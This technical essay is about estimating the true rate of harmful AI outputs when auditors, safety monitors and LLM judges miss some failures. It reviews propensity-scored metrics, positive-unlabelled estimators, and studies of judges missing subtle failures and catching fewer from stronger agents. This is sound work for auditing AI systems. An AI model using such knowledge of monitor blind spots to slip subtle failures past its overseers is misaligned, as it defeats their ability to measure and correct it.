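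Among the labels that qualify, propensity rises with frequency on average, but labels of the same frequency differ widely in propensity. The original plot hid this variation by showing one average for every 20 labels. Such averages may be good enough for comparing programs across hundreds of thousands of labels, but an auditor who wants the rate of one kind of harm needs the propensity for that kind, which could be far from the average.

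The plot can also show propensity rising with frequency when rarity has no effect on recording, because each propensity is the recorded count divided by the true count, and the horizontal axis is the recorded count again. Suppose that every label in a dataset truly applies to 100 articles, and editors record between 5 and 95 of them for reasons unrelated to rarity. Propensity will climb with the recorded count from 0.05 to 0.95, and a curve fitted to the plot will work well on that dataset. But in a dataset where every label applies to 1,000 articles, a label with 95 records has a propensity of 0.095, and the same curve would put it at 0.95. The curve includes an assumption about the true counts, which are what an audit is meant to estimate.

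### A precision of 326%

Over a large test set, propensity-scored precision should be close to the true precision, which can't exceed 100%. Schultheis and colleagues calculated it for PfastreXML, the labelling program that Jain and colleagues built, using the settings fitted to Wikipedia and Amazon. For the program's top suggestion, it averaged 196.96% on a Wikipedia dataset with about 587,000 test items and 326.47% on an Amazon dataset with about 153,000. These test sets are too large for chance to explain the figures.

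Published results rarely show such numbers, because researchers usually report a normalized version, which divides the score by the highest score any suggestions could have earned. This turns 196.96% into 31.16% and 326.47% into 29.93%. On the Amazon data, the divisor must have been about 1,090%. The normalized score still works for comparing programs, but it no longer estimates the true precision, and a reader who sees 29.93% has no reason to suspect that the propensities are wrong.

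These scores can be consistent with the argument that the fitted propensities are too high, even though lower propensities would raise the scores further, if a label's propensity varies from one article to another. Schultheis and colleagues point out that editors are unlikely to forget the label "Italy" when the word is in an article's title, and more likely to forget it otherwise. A program also finds the label most easily in articles with the word in the title, so it gets a large bonus for a label that was hardly ever missing from them.

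An audit could make the same mistake with no visible sign of error. A precision estimate of 326% is obviously wrong because precision can't exceed 100%, but for a rare harm, an estimated rate of 600 per 100,000 looks as believable as the true rate of 200.

### Testing the formula against measured propensities

Testing the formula properly requires measuring the propensities independently. Schultheis and colleagues did this with Yahoo R3, which contains more than 300,000 ratings of 1,000 items by about 15,400 users. Most of the ratings are for items that users picked from an algorithm's recommendations, so they are a biased sample of what people like. But 5,400 of the users also rated 10 items chosen at random.

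Schultheis and colleagues treated each item as a label and a rating of 4 or 5 as a positive. In the random part, each item had a 10 in 1,000 chance of reaching a given user, so its recorded rate there is 1% of its true rate. Suppose 0.08% of users have a positive rating for an item in the random part and 0.4% have one in the ordinary data. The item's true rate is then 0.08%/0.01, or 8%, and its propensity in the ordinary data is 0.4%/8%, or 0.05.

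They then trained a simple program on the ordinary data using propensities from several sources and measured its precision on the random ratings. They also compared each set of inverse propensities with the measured ones. The power law and the Richards curve in the table are other formulas that use only the label's frequency. Joint learning estimates the propensities from the biased data while training the program.

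| Source of the propensities | Precision of the top suggestion | Mean squared error of 1/propensity |
|---|---|---|
| None (every propensity set to 1) | 60.8% | 1,664 |
| Jain and colleagues' formula, default settings | 66.0% | 1,557 |
| Jain and colleagues' formula, fitted to these data | 48.6% | 1,260 |
| Power law, fitted | 63.5% | 513 |
| Richards curve, fitted | 71.2% | 517 |
| Joint learning | 68.1% | about 1,236 |
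| Measured separately for each item | 73.7% | – |

The default formula raised precision by about five points, a modest gain given standard errors of about two points. Its error in estimating the propensities was only 6% smaller than the error from assuming that nothing was missing. The formula's root-mean-square error was about 39 in the weight by which a prevalence estimate would multiply each record.

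Fitting the formula to the measured propensities reduced the error but made the program much worse. Schultheis and colleagues explain that many of the real propensities lay outside the range the formula can produce for so few users. With about 12,000 users in the training data, the formula's lowest possible propensity, 1/ln N, is about 0.11, so it can't multiply a record by more than about 9.4.

Among the other formulas, the power law and the Richards curve also had almost the same error, but their precision differed by nearly eight points. Higher precision is therefore poor evidence that a set of propensities would give the right prevalence. The data points were widely scattered around even the better curves, and Schultheis and colleagues suggest that frequency alone may not be enough to predict propensity.

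In another experiment, they deleted labels themselves, using either Jain and colleagues' formula or the power law, so they knew which formula was correct. They trained one program with each formula and scored both programs with each. When the scoring formula matched the deletions, the score for the top suggestion was within about 3 points of the true precision, but otherwise it could be badly wrong. On AmazonCat, a dataset of Amazon products, with labels deleted by the power law, the two programs had true precisions of 67.3% and 82.8%. Their scores under Jain and colleagues' formula were 44.9% and 44.3%, which understates both and puts the worse program slightly ahead. When the deletions followed Jain and colleagues' formula instead, a program with a true precision of 78.9% scored 389% under the power law.

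The errors here varied from label to label, so the wrong formula can distort comparisons between programs as well as estimated rates.

### A weight for rare labels

The formula is easier to defend as a way of rewarding programs for finding rare labels. A reader learns much more about the *Divine Comedy* from "Epic poems in Italian" than from "Poems". Designers of recommendation systems had long given rare items extra weight by rules of thumb, such as a power of the item's frequency or the logarithm of N/N_l. Jain and colleagues noticed that their inverse propensities resemble both rules over different ranges, and presented this as a theoretical justification for the rules. When Bing used PfastreXML to choose advertisements, the click-through rate rose by more than 5%, and PfastreXML served ads that had never received a click before.

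Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, openly use the weights to favour rare subjects. They compared programs that assign books in the German National Library subject terms from a list of about 204,000. They argue that missing a rare subject is a worse error because rare subjects are more informative, so they weight each hit and each miss by the subject's inverse propensity. They give every wrong suggestion the average weight, which keeps precision between 0 and 1. On long texts, the best conventional program beat an ensemble of language models by 0.398 to 0.364 on an unweighted score that combines precision and recall. With the weights, the ensemble won by 0.362 to 0.339. The ensemble also came first when librarians rated the usefulness of suggestions from six of the systems. That supports favouring rare subjects here, though it doesn't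 show that this formula gives the best weights.

Other recent papers mostly describe the metric in the same way. *ELMO* (2025) and *HASTE* (2026), which reduce the computing resources needed to train large labelling programs, use it to emphasize rare labels. *AGNOMIN* (2025), a system that suggests names for software functions, uses it to detect programs that predict only the most common labels. *A Simple but Effective Closed-form Solution for Extreme Multi-label Learning* (2025) describes the weight as a way both to reduce the bias from missing labels and to help with rare ones.

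One number generally can't serve as both an importance weight and a correction for missing records. Instructions for making a nerve agent would be rare and very serious, and reviewers would probably flag nearly all of them, so they deserve a large importance weight but almost no correction. If the formula gave them a low propensity because they are rare, the analyst would add failures that never happened to the estimate.

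Schultheis and colleagues also argue that if the propensities were right, propensity-scored precision would be the correct measurement, and it would make no sense to trade it off against ordinary precision. But researchers do report such trade-offs. Wydmuch and three colleagues (three of the four later helped write the critique) adjusted a program to favour labels with low propensities. On Wiki10, its propensity-scored precision rose from 12.8% to 21.8%, while its ordinary precision fell from 85.5% to 74.1%. Treating this as a trade-off makes sense only if propensity-scored precision reflects a preference for rare labels.

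Schultheis and colleagues credit Jain and colleagues with bringing missing labels to the field's attention, but argue that missing labels and rare labels need different tools. For rare labels, they suggest choosing weights to suit the application, or using a score that counts every label equally. *AstroConcepts* (2026), a collection of astrophysics papers labelled by topic, includes separate scores for common, middling and rare topics. No program scored above 0.198 out of 1 on rare topics, though according to the paper, missing labels may make those topics look harder than they are. Separate scores show where a program does badly, but they don't fill in the missing labels.

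An audit can also weight harms by importance, and it has good reason to count a nerve-agent recipe as worse than a rude reply. The weighted total then measures severity, so the audit should not report it as the number of failures.

### Harm categories with few records or none

For a category with one record in 100,000 outputs, the formula estimates ln(100,000), or about 11.5, failures. The estimate is the same for every choice of A and B and every kind of harm, even though reviewers probably overlook flattery far more often than a nerve-agent recipe.

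Reviewers in an audit may be no more likely to overlook rare harms than common ones. Unlike a Wikipedia editor, a reviewer with a list of twenty harms can read the whole list, so whether they miss a harm depends more on how hard it is to see. Subtle mistakes can therefore be common but rarely recorded.

For a category with no records, the default formula gives a propensity of about 0.067, but dividing zero records by 0.067 still gives an estimate of zero. An analyst could instead use 0.067 in the upper limit 3/(n e), which would give 45 failures per 100,000. That limit relies on a propensity derived from Wikipedia editors and Amazon shoppers, so it may not be as cautious as it looks. If the auditors catch only 1% of such failures, the limit should be 300 per 100,000.

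Prakash, Saini and colleagues (2024), including two of the formula's original authors, Prabhu and Varma, show how little reweighting can do in this situation. In *On the Necessity of World Knowledge for Mitigating Missing Labels*, they prove under simplified assumptions that if every positive example depending on some piece of knowledge is missing, the training data contain no information about which such examples are positive. They also ran a simulation with Wikipedia titles and categories, keeping a category only if a search model ranked it among its top 200 for the title, then deleting some of the remaining labels with known probabilities. Training with those exact probabilities raised recall, the share of correct categories found among a program's top 100 suggestions, by about 2 points. Adding missing labels with the help of outside text raised it by another 13 points.

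Training on a random sample worked better still. When Prakash and colleagues trained the program on a random 2.8% of the correct pairs of titles and categories, recall was about 37%, compared with 12% for the biased data. For a harm that auditors never mark, the equivalent is to have someone who can recognize the harm check a random sample of outputs.

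## Can the true rate be identified from recorded failures and unlabelled outputs alone?

The frequency formula ignores the content of the outputs. An audit file usually includes their text, so an analyst could instead compare the unmarked outputs with the recorded failures. If many of them closely resemble recorded failures, the auditors have probably missed many failures. Many estimators for positive-unlabelled data use this idea. They don't require anyone to review an output again, but they rely on assumptions that an analyst can't check from the file alone.

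### One record, many explanations

Let y(x) be the probability that an output with visible features x is harmful, and s(x) the probability that auditors record it as harmful. If nobody marks harmless outputs, then

s(x) = e(x) · y(x)

An analyst can estimate s(x) from the file, but not its two factors separately. In the running example, the recorded rate of 0.046% fits a prevalence of 0.2% and a propensity of 0.23. It fits equally well with a prevalence of 0.046% and a propensity of 1, meaning that auditors catch every harmful output. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that a propensity of 1 for every item always explains the data perfectly.

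Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of data. Prevalence is not identifiable here unless the analyst adds assumptions. Without them, the data show only that prevalence is at least as high as the recorded rate of 0.046%, and a larger audit would only measure that recorded rate more precisely.

### What a constant propensity adds

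Under the "selected completely at random" assumption, e(x) has the same value, e, for every failure. The recorded failures are therefore a representative sample of all failures, so the analyst can learn from them what harmful outputs look like, but not how many there are.

In 2008, Elkan and Noto showed that the propensity e can be identified if some outputs are certain to be harmful. For those outputs, y(x) is 1, so s(x) equals e. Suppose 100 outputs recommend a dose that is always lethal, and the auditors marked 23 of them. This gives a propensity of 0.23, which is assumed to be the same for all other failures.

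Their preferred estimator doesn't require the analyst to find such outputs (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*). The analyst trains a classifier to predict from an output's features whether auditors recorded it. The classifier has to be calibrated. For example, auditors should have recorded about 20% of the outputs it gives a 20% probability. The analyst then uses the average of its predictions over the recorded failures as the propensity.

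This works if every output that looks like a recorded failure is harmful. Otherwise the average is e · ȳ, where ȳ is the average of y(x) over the recorded failures, and the estimated prevalence is θ/ȳ instead of θ. If only half of the outputs that look like recorded failures are harmful, the estimate in the running example is 400 failures instead of 200.

This problem is much worse when harms are rare. If only 0.2% of outputs are harmful, a feature has to be about 4,500 times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones for an output with that feature to be 90% likely to be harmful. If 45% of outputs were harmful, the feature would need to be only 11 times as common.

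Suppose the log contains only the topic of each output, and all 200 failures are among 10,000 answers about medicines. The auditors marked 46 of these answers, so s(x) is 0.46% for medicines and zero for everything else. Elkan and Noto's estimator would give a propensity of 0.0046, which would imply that all 10,000 answers were harmful.

### Harmless outputs that look harmful

Some conditions are weaker than certain harm. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) ranks the usual conditions by strength. The weakest is irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of negatives not be a mixture that contains the distribution of positives. In an audit, this means that no fraction of the harmless outputs may have the same distribution over the visible features as the harmful outputs.

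To see why this matters, let f₊, f₋ and f be the distributions of features among harmful outputs, harmless outputs and all outputs. Then

f = θ f₊ + (1 − θ) f₋

Under selected completely at random, the analyst can estimate f₊ from the recorded failures and f from the whole file. A natural estimate of θ is the largest share of f that could consist of f₊. If a fraction κ of the harmless outputs is a hidden copy of the harmful ones, this largest share is

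θ + (1 − θ) κ

Irreducibility means that κ is zero, so the largest share equals the prevalence. It requires that there be kinds of output for which the probability of harm comes arbitrarily close to 1, but no kind has to be certainly harmful.

At low prevalence, even a tiny κ causes a large relative error. If κ is 0.1%, meaning that one harmless output in a thousand belongs to the hidden copy, a prevalence of 0.2% looks like 0.3%, and a prevalence of 0.1% looks like 0.2%. This error remains however many outputs the auditors review. In the example where the log records only topics, κ is almost 10%, because harmless answers about medicines look exactly like harmful ones in the log.

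The file can't show whether κ is zero, since any prevalence between the recorded rate and the largest share would produce the same data. Without irreducibility, the largest share is still a valid upper limit if the propensity is constant. But in the medicines example the limits are 46 and 10,000 failures, a range too wide to be of much use.

### One estimator, step by step

Dos Reis and colleagues developed a simple estimator called Passive Aggressive Threshold (PAT). The analyst first scores every output by how much it resembles the recorded failures. Their version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an output lies from the centre of the recorded failures, adjusted for how those failures are spread.

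Next, the analyst chooses a threshold that, say, 75% of the recorded failures pass. If the recorded failures are a fair sample, about 75% of the unrecorded failures should pass as well. The analyst counts the unmarked outputs above the threshold and divides by 0.75. To depend less on one threshold, dos Reis and colleagues repeat this for shares from 75% down to 25% and take the median.

Suppose the running example had a constant propensity of 0.23. About 115 of the 154 unrecorded failures would pass the threshold, and dividing that number by 0.75 would give 154. Adding the 46 recorded failures would give 200, the correct total.

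This calculation assumes that no harmless output passes the threshold. If 0.1% of the 99,800 harmless outputs did, the count would rise by about 100 and the estimate to 333 failures. If 1% did, the estimate would be about 1,530. At low prevalence, harmless outputs that pass the threshold distort the estimate in the same way as an auditor's false marks.

### Errors larger than the rate

In published tests, these estimators have been far too inaccurate for rare harms. Bekker and Davis compared nine of them on 11 data sets in which between 10% and 76% of the items were positive. They hid labels completely at random, so the main assumption was true. On average, the best estimator, which was their own, missed the true share of positives by 8 percentage points, Elkan and Noto's missed it by 27, and the worst missed it by 37. An error of 8 points is 40 times the prevalence in the running example.

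Dos Reis and colleagues varied the true share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On recordings of frog calls, PAT was off by 2 points on average, while Elkan and Noto's estimator was off by 13 or 15, depending on a classifier setting. On one dataset from a sensor that identifies flying insects, PAT's error was 9 points. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 25 points.

Neither comparison included a true rate above zero but below 9%. The errors may well shrink when positives are rare, but they would have to shrink a great deal. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an analyst who always answers "zero" is off by 0.1 percentage points. The uncorrected recorded rate in the running example is off by 0.154 points, so an error of 2 points would be about 13 times as large as the error from making no correction.

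Having few failures also limits precision. Suppose an analyst knows that 20 outputs are harmful and that their propensity is typical. The auditors would record 4.6 of them on average, and the estimated propensity would have a standard error of about 41% of its value. An analyst who has to search for such outputs would also tend to overestimate the propensity, because the kind of output with the highest recorded rate may rank first by chance. In the extreme case, a group whose only output was recorded gives an estimate of 1.

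A similar bias arises when the propensity isn't constant. Bekker and Davis report that estimators that assume a constant propensity overestimate it, because they rely on the region where recording is most frequent. In the running example, if only overt failures are recognizably harmful, the analyst will find a propensity of 0.5 and estimate 92 failures instead of 200.

### Propensities that depend on visible features

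Under the selected-at-random assumption, the propensity can vary with visible features. But if every feature can affect it in any way, the analyst can't tell a low propensity from a low probability of harm. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, and that the analyst knows which ones. For example, the propensity might depend on an output's language but not on its topic.

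The analyst can then split the outputs by language and treat the propensity as constant within each group. Irreducibility, or a similar condition, must still hold within every group. The groups also shrink quickly as features are added, since ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups and the running example has only 46 records.

If the propensities are known, Bekker and colleagues can train a classifier for harm without bias. They give each recorded failure a weight of 1/e as a positive example, and add a copy of it as a negative example with a weight of 1 − 1/e, which is below zero. A failure with a propensity of 0.05 therefore counts as 20 positives and minus 19 negatives. The 19 extra positives stand for missed failures. The method also counts those missed failures as negatives, because they are among the unmarked outputs, and the minus 19 cancels this out. For estimating prevalence, the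 weighting reduces to the average of s/e.

When the propensities are unknown, the method needs a way to estimate them. Bekker and Davis's algorithm, SAR-EM, trains a model of harm and a model of recording together. If the current models give an unmarked output a harm probability of f and a propensity of e, the probability that it is a missed failure is

f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

With f = 0.5 and e = 0.23, the probability that an unlabelled output is a failure is about 0.44. The algorithm then retrains the harm model, counting the output as 0.44 of a failure and 0.56 of a harmless output. It retrains the recording model on the probable failures, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

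This procedure can settle on the useless solution in which every propensity is 1. To avoid that, Bekker and Davis multiply the estimated propensities by 0.9 in each round before calculating how many failures the auditors missed. This favours explanations with more missed failures, but the designers chose the factor of 0.9 rather than estimating it from the data.

They tested the algorithm on messages from online newsgroups. Each of the 12 tasks was to separate messages on two subjects, such as science and sport. Whether a message kept its label depended on three common words, and the algorithm was given those words. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the tasks.

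| Training method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| All true labels available | 0.74 |
| True propensities known | 0.69 |
| Propensities estimated by SAR-EM | 0.69 |
| One constant propensity assumed | 0.60 |
| Separate constant propensity in each group | 0.38 |

Estimating the propensities worked as well as knowing them in tasks where positives made up 40% to 60% of the messages. The method that split the data into eight groups did worst, even though its assumptions about the propensity were correct. When Bekker and Davis removed most of the positives, leaving about 23%, the tasks became harder and knowing the propensities became an advantage.

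Bekker and colleagues ran a larger test on eight data sets, with 11% to 55% positives and propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. SAR-EM again beat methods that assume a constant propensity. They call its propensity estimates very accurate because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on seven of the eight data sets, and often close to zero. A threshold of 0.1 is too loose for an audit, because guessing 0.5 for every item would have given an error of at most 0.09.

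### Two logistic curves

Another way to separate harm from recording is to assume a mathematical form for each. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, use a logistic curve for both:

y(x) = σ(β₀ + β·x) and e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

All features may now affect both harm and recording. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that only one pair of curves can produce a given s(x), but s(x) doesn't determine which curve is harm and which is recording. If the probability of harm is around 0.2% and the probability of recording is around 23%, the same data also fit a harm probability of 23% and a recording probability of 0.2%. Choosing the second pair would give an estimate of 23,000 failures per 100,000 outputs instead of 200.

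To choose between the two, they assume that the coefficients for harm are larger in total absolute size than those for recording. This may be reasonable for rare harms, because a very low probability requires a large negative β₀. But the data can't confirm the assumption, and the answer can depend on the units used to measure the features.

Even with the right choice, the method depends on the exact shape of the curves. A logistic curve levels off at 1, so if the propensity is constant, s(x) levels off at e. This is Elkan and Noto's argument, with the region where harm is certain taken from the curve. When harm is unlikely, s(x) is far below that level. The lower end of the curve is almost exactly exponential, and multiplying an exponential curve by 0.23 has the same effect as lowering β₀.

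Suppose one model has a propensity of 0.23 and another has a propensity of 1, with β₀ lowered to match. For outputs with a 50% probability of harm under the first model, the first model predicts that auditors would record 11.5% as harmful and the second predicts 18.7%, a difference that is easy to detect. For outputs with a 1% probability of harm under the first model, the relative difference between the predicted recording rates is less than 1%. The analyst would need about 17,000 recorded failures among such outputs just to make the random error as small as that difference.

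The experiments by Furmańczyk and colleagues mostly measure how well a classifier predicts the true class. They compared several algorithms on two artificial and eight real data sets, over 100 random splits. With constant propensities between 0.05 and 0.95, their main algorithm gave the most accurate probabilities on eight of the ten data sets. It did about as well on artificial data that didn't follow a logistic curve as on data that did. But about half of the items in each artificial set were positive, so that comparison provides little evidence about rare harms.

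One of their simpler algorithms uses the midpoint between the estimated s(x) and 1 instead of estimating the propensity. To their surprise, it worked quite well and beat the others on a diabetes data set. In the running example, the midpoint would be about 0.5 for nearly every output, which gives about 92 failures instead of 200.

*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) uses the same two curves and lists the assumed form of the propensity as a limitation. It also describes neural-network methods that avoid this assumption, but they need the share of positives as an input, which is the rate an auditor is trying to estimate.

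### Agent alarms and LLM judges

Some uses of positive-unlabelled data need only the order of the probabilities. Bekker and Davis's survey describes a common situation in which positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labelled. Sorting items by s(x) then gives the same order as sorting by y(x), although s(x) underestimates y(x). The order is enough to decide which outputs a reviewer should read next, and recent work on AI agents mostly has this kind of goal.

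Yan and colleagues want to find the false alarms among a safety monitor's warnings, so their positives are safe agent runs. For each of four combinations of monitor and test set, they have 40 verified safe runs that raised no alarm, whereas the hidden positives all raised one.

They don't assume that labels are missing at random, because the monitor accepted all the known positives and flagged all the hidden ones. In the terms used here, a false alarm has a propensity of zero, so they can't divide by the propensity. Their method instead adjusts the known safe runs to look more like runs that trigger alarms, then combines the rankings of several classifiers.

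The method ranks alarms for human review. Of the 510 alarms, 239 were false. The top 5% of the ranking, or 27 alarms, contained about 23 false ones on average, compared with 17 for the best existing positive-unlabelled method. SAR-EM's top 5% contained 12, about as many as a random selection would, so modelling the selection with visible features didn't help here.

The method estimates a "safe mass" among the alarms, which only controls how strongly the training treats alarms as unsafe. Multiplying it by eight barely lowered the quality of the ranking. Yan and colleagues say it isn't meant to estimate the share of false alarms, though a reader could mistake it for that share. The estimated safe mass was between 1.0% and 2.4%, while the actual share of false alarms was between 39% and 58%, so the mistake would give a figure too low by a factor of 22 to 45.

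Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) audit LLM judges that choose the better of two answers in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. A positive is a choice that agrees with human preference. The labelled positives are pairs for which people have confirmed the better answer, and the unlabelled items are pairs that only the LLM has judged. The method uses a numerical representation of the answers to match part of the unlabelled group to the labelled positives, and reverses the judge's choice where the match is poor.

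Their theory assumes that the confirmed pairs have the same distribution as all positives, which amounts to the "selected completely at random" assumption. It also assumes that agreements and disagreements occupy separate regions. The first assumption fits badly with their motivation, since they say human reviewers tend to concentrate on fluent or high-impact answers.

The corrections often helped. With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose for all six types of question, in one case from 38% to 63%. But with Llemma-7B, which specializes in mathematics, agreement on one type fell from 64% to 52%. These figures measure the quality of the corrected choices, not the accuracy of an estimated error rate.

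The method also requires a choice of what fraction of the unlabelled group to match, and its theoretical guarantee holds only if this fraction is no larger than the true share of positives. Zhang, Ding and colleagues estimate the fraction by setting aside some human-labelled pairs and counting how often the judge agrees with people. The estimate therefore depends on ordinary labelled data, which includes disagreements as well as agreements. They list a more principled way of inferring the share as future work.

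## What happens when the chance of recording depends on the failure itself?

The methods for positive-unlabelled data assume that the propensity is constant or depends only on features in the log. Neither is true in the running example, where auditors catch half of the overt failures and one in twenty of the subtle ones, and the log doesn't show which failures are subtle. Dividing the number of recorded failures by the average propensity across all failures can still give the right total, but the easiest ways of measuring that average tend to overestimate it.

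### Why an average is enough

Jain and colleagues' theorem uses the propensity

Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) = e

which is an average over all positives. Schultheis and colleagues point out that this doesn't imply

Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = e

which would mean that the propensity is the same whatever the features x. Anyone who scores a labelling program needs this stronger condition, because the program looks at x to choose its suggestions.

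A prevalence estimate doesn't need the stronger condition, because it equals the corrected loss of a program that predicts "harmless" for every output, whatever the value of x. The average propensity of 0.23 therefore gives the right total in the example, although no single failure has that propensity.

That average has to cover every failure in the stated population, including the ones nobody noticed. Call it ē, and let a be the propensity that the analyst assumes. The expected recorded rate is θē, so

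expected estimate = θ × ē / a

If a is twice ē, the estimate is half the true rate. In the example, a = 0.5 gives an estimate of 200 × 0.23/0.5, or 92 failures per 100,000. Reviewing more outputs doesn't reduce this error, because ē/a stays the same. In an audit of 10 million outputs, the interval within two standard errors of the estimate would run from about 89 to 95 per 100,000, which is narrow but far from the true rate of 200.

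The same formula applies within a group. An analyst who corrects English and Finnish outputs separately needs the average propensity for each language, however much the failures within that language differ.

### Measuring the propensity on the wrong failures

The share of outputs that auditors reviewed is the easiest figure to obtain. Bekker and Davis treat the propensity as known when the analyst understands how positives get labeled, as in a hospital with a protocol for testing people. But a protocol determines who takes the test, and a patient with the disease can still test negative. If the auditors in the running example read a random half of the outputs, they would record 23 failures on average. Dividing by 0.5 gives 46, which corrects for the outputs that nobody read but not for the failures that auditors missed in the outputs they did read.

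Planting known failures in the reviewers' queue measures the propensity directly. But someone has to write or collect those failures, and overt ones, such as an answer that urges an overdose, are easier to think of than subtle ones, such as a plausible answer with a misplaced decimal point. The measured propensity is 0.5 if every planted failure is overt and 0.41 if four in five are.

Another shortcut is to give the recorded failures to new reviewers who don't know that anyone flagged them. Suppose the new reviewers are as skilled as the old ones and make their mistakes independently. The recorded failures are still a biased sample, since a failure with a propensity of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be among them as one with a propensity of 0.05. The average propensity in this sample is E[e²]/E[e], which equals

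ē + Var(e)/ē

where Var(e) is the variance of the propensity across all failures. This is higher than ē unless all failures are equally easy to record. In the example, the variance is 0.0486, which gives the 0.44 calculated earlier for the recorded failures.

| Source of the assumed propensity | Value | Expected estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs reviewed, if auditors read all of them | 1 | 46 |
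| Planted failures, all overt | 0.5 | 92 |
| New review of the recorded failures | 0.44 | 104 |
| Planted failures, four in five overt | 0.41 | 112 |
| Representative sample of all failures | 0.23 | 200 |
| Planted failures, all subtle | 0.05 | 920 |

An analyst can also overestimate the rate, as the last row shows. Underestimates are probably more common, because people who need examples of failures tend to use ones they recognize easily.

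It is hard to find out how much LLM judges' propensity to flag harm varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares their verdicts on users' queries. Every judge rated fewer than 10% of the queries about violence as safe, but most judges rated most of the queries about operational misuse as safe. The pattern was similar when the researchers translated the queries into other languages. The verdicts alone can't show whether the judges tend to miss harmful queries about misuse or whether many of those queries were harmless.

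*AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of LLM judges on conversations with AI companions, found that the judges struggled most with harm that depends on context or implied intent, such as manipulation. This result concerns precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct, so it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the judges missed. False flags can also be a serious problem, as one model flagged 417 of 465 safe conversations.

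### When the mix of failures changes

Even a correct average can go out of date. Suppose the developers fix 60 of the 80 overt failures and none of the 120 subtle ones. That leaves 140 failures, of which the auditors now record 10 overt and 6 subtle ones on average. Dividing these 16 records by the old average of 0.23 gives an estimate of about 70. The estimate has fallen by 65%, while the true rate has fallen by only 30%. The auditors are as good as before, but the average propensity has dropped to 0.11 because a larger share of the remaining failures are subtle.

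The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges assumes that, given an answer's true label, the judge is equally likely to accept it in the calibration data and in the test data. The prevalence of failures can differ between the two datasets, but a different mix of failures will generally break the assumption. Lee and colleagues also discuss a weaker version that conditions on factors such as the answer's length or style as well. This helps if the analyst can observe the factors that matter, but in the running example the analyst can't observe subtlety.

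There is good evidence that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between AI systems. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 software issues. Three LLM judges decided whether each patch resolved its issue, and Li compared their verdicts with automated test results. If we count patches that don't pass the tests as failures, a judge's propensity is the share of failures it rejects. Across agents, this share ranged from 5% to 92.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 31% to 98% for GPT-6 Sol. The extremes are uncertain because some agents had few failed patches.

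The judges caught fewer failures from better agents. To rule out differences in the issues that agents failed, Li compared how often the judges accepted each agent's failed patches with how often they accepted other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The rank correlation between this difference and the agent's success rate averaged 0.82 over the three judges. A later test with eight configurations of a different agent system gave 0.94 on the same issues. The automated tests can be wrong, and independent human review of the patches is still pending. If harmful outputs follow the same pattern, the chance of recording one will fall as models improve, and a correction estimated on older models will exaggerate the improvement.

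Other patterns were less consistent. On web-browsing tasks, judges were more likely to accept an agent's failure if other agents had solved the same task. In the coding data, judges were 38 to 48 percentage points less likely to accept a failed patch if every other agent had solved the issue, which was the opposite of what Li expected. So an analyst can't assume that what makes failures hard to notice in one kind of work also makes them hard to notice in another.

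Li also tested the effect of reusing old error rates in 60 comparisons, covering 20 pairs of successive agent versions and three judges. Without correction, the judges' estimate of the difference in success rates was off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Changes in the judges' error rates weren't the only cause, because the correction also magnifies noise. But the correction raised the error by a factor of about five in the real data, compared with an average of 1.7 in simulations where a judge's errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch worked.

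Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why reusing error rates can cause such a large bias. Any mismatch is divided by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a J of 0.2, a mismatch of 2 points becomes a bias of 10 points. If auditors make no false marks, J equals the propensity, so a propensity of 0.23 multiplies the mismatch by 4.3.

Fiedler's example uses MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. On maths answers from two models, the judge Gemma 4 31B had J values of 0.64 and 0.67, so using one set of error rates for both models would do little harm. On biology answers from the same models, the values were 0.18 and 0.53, and using one set of error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

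### Correcting each kind of failure separately

An analyst can avoid relying on the mix by giving each kind of failure its own propensity. If R_k is the number of records of kind k and e_k is its propensity, the estimated number of failures is

Σ R_k / e_k

In the running example, this gives the correct total of 200. After the developers fix the 60 overt failures, it gives 10/0.5 + 6/0.05, or 140, which is also correct. Sorting the records takes little work because there are few of them.

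The groups have to be based on whatever affects recording. Suppose the analyst instead groups the failures by language, and 40% of the failures in each language are overt. The propensity is then 0.23 in both languages. If the analyst measures it using only overt failures, the result is 0.5 in both, and the estimated total is still 92.

The analyst also has to know about every kind of failure. Suppose the model in the example also gives 60 answers that cite nonexistent medical guidelines, and the reviewers never look up citations. The true total is now 260, but the reviewers still produce 46 records on average, and correcting the overt and subtle failures separately still gives an estimate of 200. The analyst can't tell from the file that this audit differs from the original one.

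The pooled correction could account for these 60 failures only if we knew the average propensity over all 260. That average is 46/260, or about 0.177, and dividing 46 by it gives 260. But nobody can calculate it without finding the false citations in some other way.

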